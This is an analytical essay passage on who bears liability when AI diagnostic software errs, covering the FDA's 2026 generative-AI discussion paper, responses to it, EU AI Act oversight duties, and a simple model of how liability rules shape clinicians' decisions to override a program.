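If a program that checks eye photographs for one disease misses it in a good photograph, the maker should pay, and if the program refers the patient but nobody books the appointment, the clinic should pay. Liability is less clear when the patient also has early glaucoma, which the program does not look for but an eye specialist examining the patient might have noticed. The maker can reply that the program worked as labeled, and the clinic can reply that it had no reason to look at the photograph. Someone has to warn the patient that a clear result covers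 only one disease, and whoever had that duty is most likely to be liable.

Prunoiu, Juverdeanu and colleagues (2026), in *Legal and ethical reflections on the use of artificial intelligence*, suggest that liability should depend on how autonomous the program is. A doctor who approves the output of a decision aid would bear the risk, while a developer would probably be liable if defective software acting alone injured a patient. They also want to narrow clinicians' responsibility without making programmers fully liable, so there might be nobody who owes some injured patients full compensation. They acknowledge that the literature has no definitive answer.

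### Examining a program like a doctor

On August 18, 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, which Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) first reported. These devices accept almost any question and may give different answers to the same question, so their makers cannot test every input.

According to Mondaq (2026), the FDA proposes to rate a device's risk by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. The levels of independence, from lowest to highest, are giving information, directing someone to act, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting alone. A device that prescribes antibiotics by itself for confirmed strep throat would be rated less risky than one that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke by itself. The FDA is also considering a higher risk rating for software that measures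 or processes signals, because users often can't verify the basis of the result. Under the Cures Act, a clinician's ability to check that basis helps determine whether the FDA regulates a program at all. With this change, it would also affect how strictly the FDA regulates the program.

The FDA modeled its approach to testing on the way doctors qualify. It noted that "clinicians are not evaluated through exhaustive testing of every scenario they may encounter" (quoted in Mondaq's *FDA's Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past*, 2026). The first phase, comparable to board exams, would test a device's knowledge, analysis, safety and communication. In the second, comparable to supervised practice, the maker would show that the device works with real or realistic patients. The maker might run it in the background of a clinic without anyone acting on its output, have clinicians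 judge its answers to real cases, or, for the riskiest devices, conduct a randomized trial.

The comparison is useful because it moves attention from single answers to competence over a range of cases, but a program should have to pass a harder exam than a doctor does. An exam can sample a doctor's knowledge because someone who answers the sampled questions well can usually answer similar ones, whereas a planted hint can mislead a language model that does very well in exams. A program also repeats any weakness in every clinic that uses it, while a doctor's colleagues may not share hers.

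A supplier can also change the underlying model after the device has passed testing. The FDA suggests repeating the tests periodically and having clinicians review samples of real cases. It is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale if the device is monitored this way afterward. This is reasonable only if someone reviews enough cases to notice a decline in performance, and hospitals have rarely collected this kind of evidence about the programs they already use.

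None of this is binding. On its page for *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the FDA says the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and does not consider whether the agency would need new legal powers. According to the second Mondaq article, the approach would almost certainly require Congress to change the law. Rick Abramson, who heads digital health at the FDA, has said the goal is "formal policy guidance", according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Meanwhile, the FDA is working with developers and has given Breakthrough status, which speeds up review but is not approval, to two programs that draft chest X-ray reports for a radiologist to check.

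### The replies of autumn 2026

The FDA asked for comments by October 19 and received more than 500, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. The AMA called for risk-based oversight that protects patients and still supports responsible innovation. Other groups representing hospitals and doctors asked the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of their devices, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*).

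The FDA can grant only part of this request. It can require a maker to test a device, monitor it and correct its faults, which would give clinicians much of the answer they want when a program is wrong. But state courts and legislatures generally decide who compensates an injured patient, and a doctor could still lose a malpractice case over a device the FDA had examined thoroughly.

Industry's main concern was the burden of regulation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two axes but warns that an overly strict or loose framework could delay useful tools or discourage investment. The Chamber, whose members include health systems as well as developers, does not want the FDA to stretch "device" to cover software that the law excludes. It also wants clinician oversight to be central to the design of the rules.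 Doctors' groups want oversight too, but "clinician oversight" can mean either that a doctor has the power to stop a program or that she takes the blame for it.

*How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026), published on November 3, reported that the FDA still planned to develop a policy.

### Human oversight in European law

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, a category that includes much diagnostic software. Under Article 14, the maker must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Under Article 26(2), the hospital must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Oversight is thus an additional duty that comes with regulation in Europe, whereas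 an American maker can use independent review to avoid having its software regulated as a device.

The AI Act does not require a doctor to read every case. *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* discusses a program that clears some prostate scans by itself. Its makers would send uncertain scans to a radiologist, let users override any result, and match oversight to the risk. A user who notices a blurred scan, for example, should pass it to a radiologist and record why. Europe's existing Medical Device Regulation has no specific rule on human oversight, although its general safety requirements may imply that users need a way to override the program.

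*The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for healthcare facilities, recommends dashboards that explain the output and procedures for overriding it. Hospitals should be cautious about the dashboards, since explanations did little to protect clinicians from a biased model in the Michigan experiment. The duty to give overseers real authority is more promising, because a nurse who notices that a program is failing can do little if only the supplier can switch it off.

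The EU's Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect on July 27, 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems, including these duties, to December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The later date applies to AI in products that other European safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. Until then, a European hospital can prepare for Article 14, but it mainly has to follow the older device rules for its diagnostic software.

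| Document | Legal force | Part the clinician's check plays |
|---|---|---|
| FDA draft policy, late 1980s | Never final, withdrawn | A reason to exempt expert systems |
| Informatics societies' recommendations, 1997 | Proposal | Helps decide which systems the FDA should regulate |
| Cures Act, 2016 | Binding law | One of four conditions for not being a device |
| FDA guidance, January 2026 | Not binding | Explains how the FDA reads those conditions |
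| FDA discussion paper, August 2026 | Request for comment | One influence on the level of risk |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Binding law, postponed for medical devices | A duty in addition to device regulation |

### Should the clinician be liable?

One argument for holding the clinician liable is that, unlike the program, she has examined the patient and can notice facts missing from its data, such as a broken leg. She can also order another test before anyone acts. Liability gives her a reason to check the program's conclusion, which she might otherwise simply approve. It also gives the patient an identifiable person to ask for an explanation, and her insurance can pay a claim. A textbook chapter by Goodman, Cushman and Miller (2014), in *Ethics in Biomedical and Health Informatics*, holds that software should not be allowed to overrule a human decision. It would be odd to give doctors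 that power without making them responsible for how they use it.

The argument against holding the clinician liable is that she often can't do what the law would blame her for not doing. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, considers a nominal human check insufficient if clinicians cannot reliably detect errors, lack the time to question the output, or face too many recommendations. In experiments, clinicians have missed many of the programs' errors. The maker, by contrast, chose the training data and can see results from every clinic. Suppose an update causes a program to miss one more case in every 1,000. A doctor who uses it for 1,000 patients a year will see about one such case a year and probably put it down to bad luck. If 500 doctors use it that much and their clinics report the final diagnoses, the maker will have about 500 cases a year from which to find the fault.

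Liability also affects which diagnosis a doctor chooses, and here the details matter more than either side usually admits. Suppose that she and the program disagree, that one of them is right, and that both possible mistakes would do the patient equal harm. Let *p* be the probability that she is right, and let *k* be how many times as likely she is to be held liable for a mistake made by overriding the program as for one made by following it. Her risk from overriding is proportional to (1 − *p*) × *k*, and her risk from following is proportional to *p*. She protects herself by overriding only if

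*p* > *k* ÷ (*k* + 1).

Overriding the program is better for the patient whenever *p* is above one half, but the doctor's own interest has the same threshold only if *k* is 1. If courts are twice as hard on doctors who reject a program's advice, she needs to be more than two-thirds sure before overriding is in her interest. In 100 disagreements where she has a 60 percent chance of being right, she would protect herself by following the program, and 60 patients would get a wrong diagnosis instead of 40. If courts are half as hard on doctors who reject the advice, she has a reason to override even when her chance of being right is only 40 percent, and 60 patients in 100 would again get a wrong diagnosis instead of 40.

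This is a problem for the provider groups' position if they want it to extend to lawsuits. If the developer paid for every mistake made by following the program and the doctor still paid for those made by overriding it, *k* would be enormous and she would have a strong financial reason never to override. Shifting liability to developers works better if courts judge the doctor by the same standard either way, namely whether her decision was reasonable given what she could find out at the time.

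A workable division would make the developer liable for faults in the program and the clinician liable for ignoring what she could see in the patient. This need not be too expensive for developers. If a program reads a million films a year and its faults lead to 20 successful claims averaging $500,000, insurance against them would add about $10 to the price of each reading, before the insurer's own costs. A small company might struggle to find such insurance, and Prunoiu and colleagues worry that more liability would slow development. But patients already bear the cost of these injuries when nobody compensates them.

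A hospital that wants liability divided this way also has to check its contract with the software supplier. In *Challenges in ethics, safety, best practices, and oversight regarding HIT vendors* (Goodman, Berner and colleagues, 2010), a task force of the American Medical Informatics Association found that some suppliers of health software required hospitals and clinics to indemnify them, which means covering the supplier's losses if a patient sues. Under such a clause, the hospital would pay even if a court found the supplier at fault.
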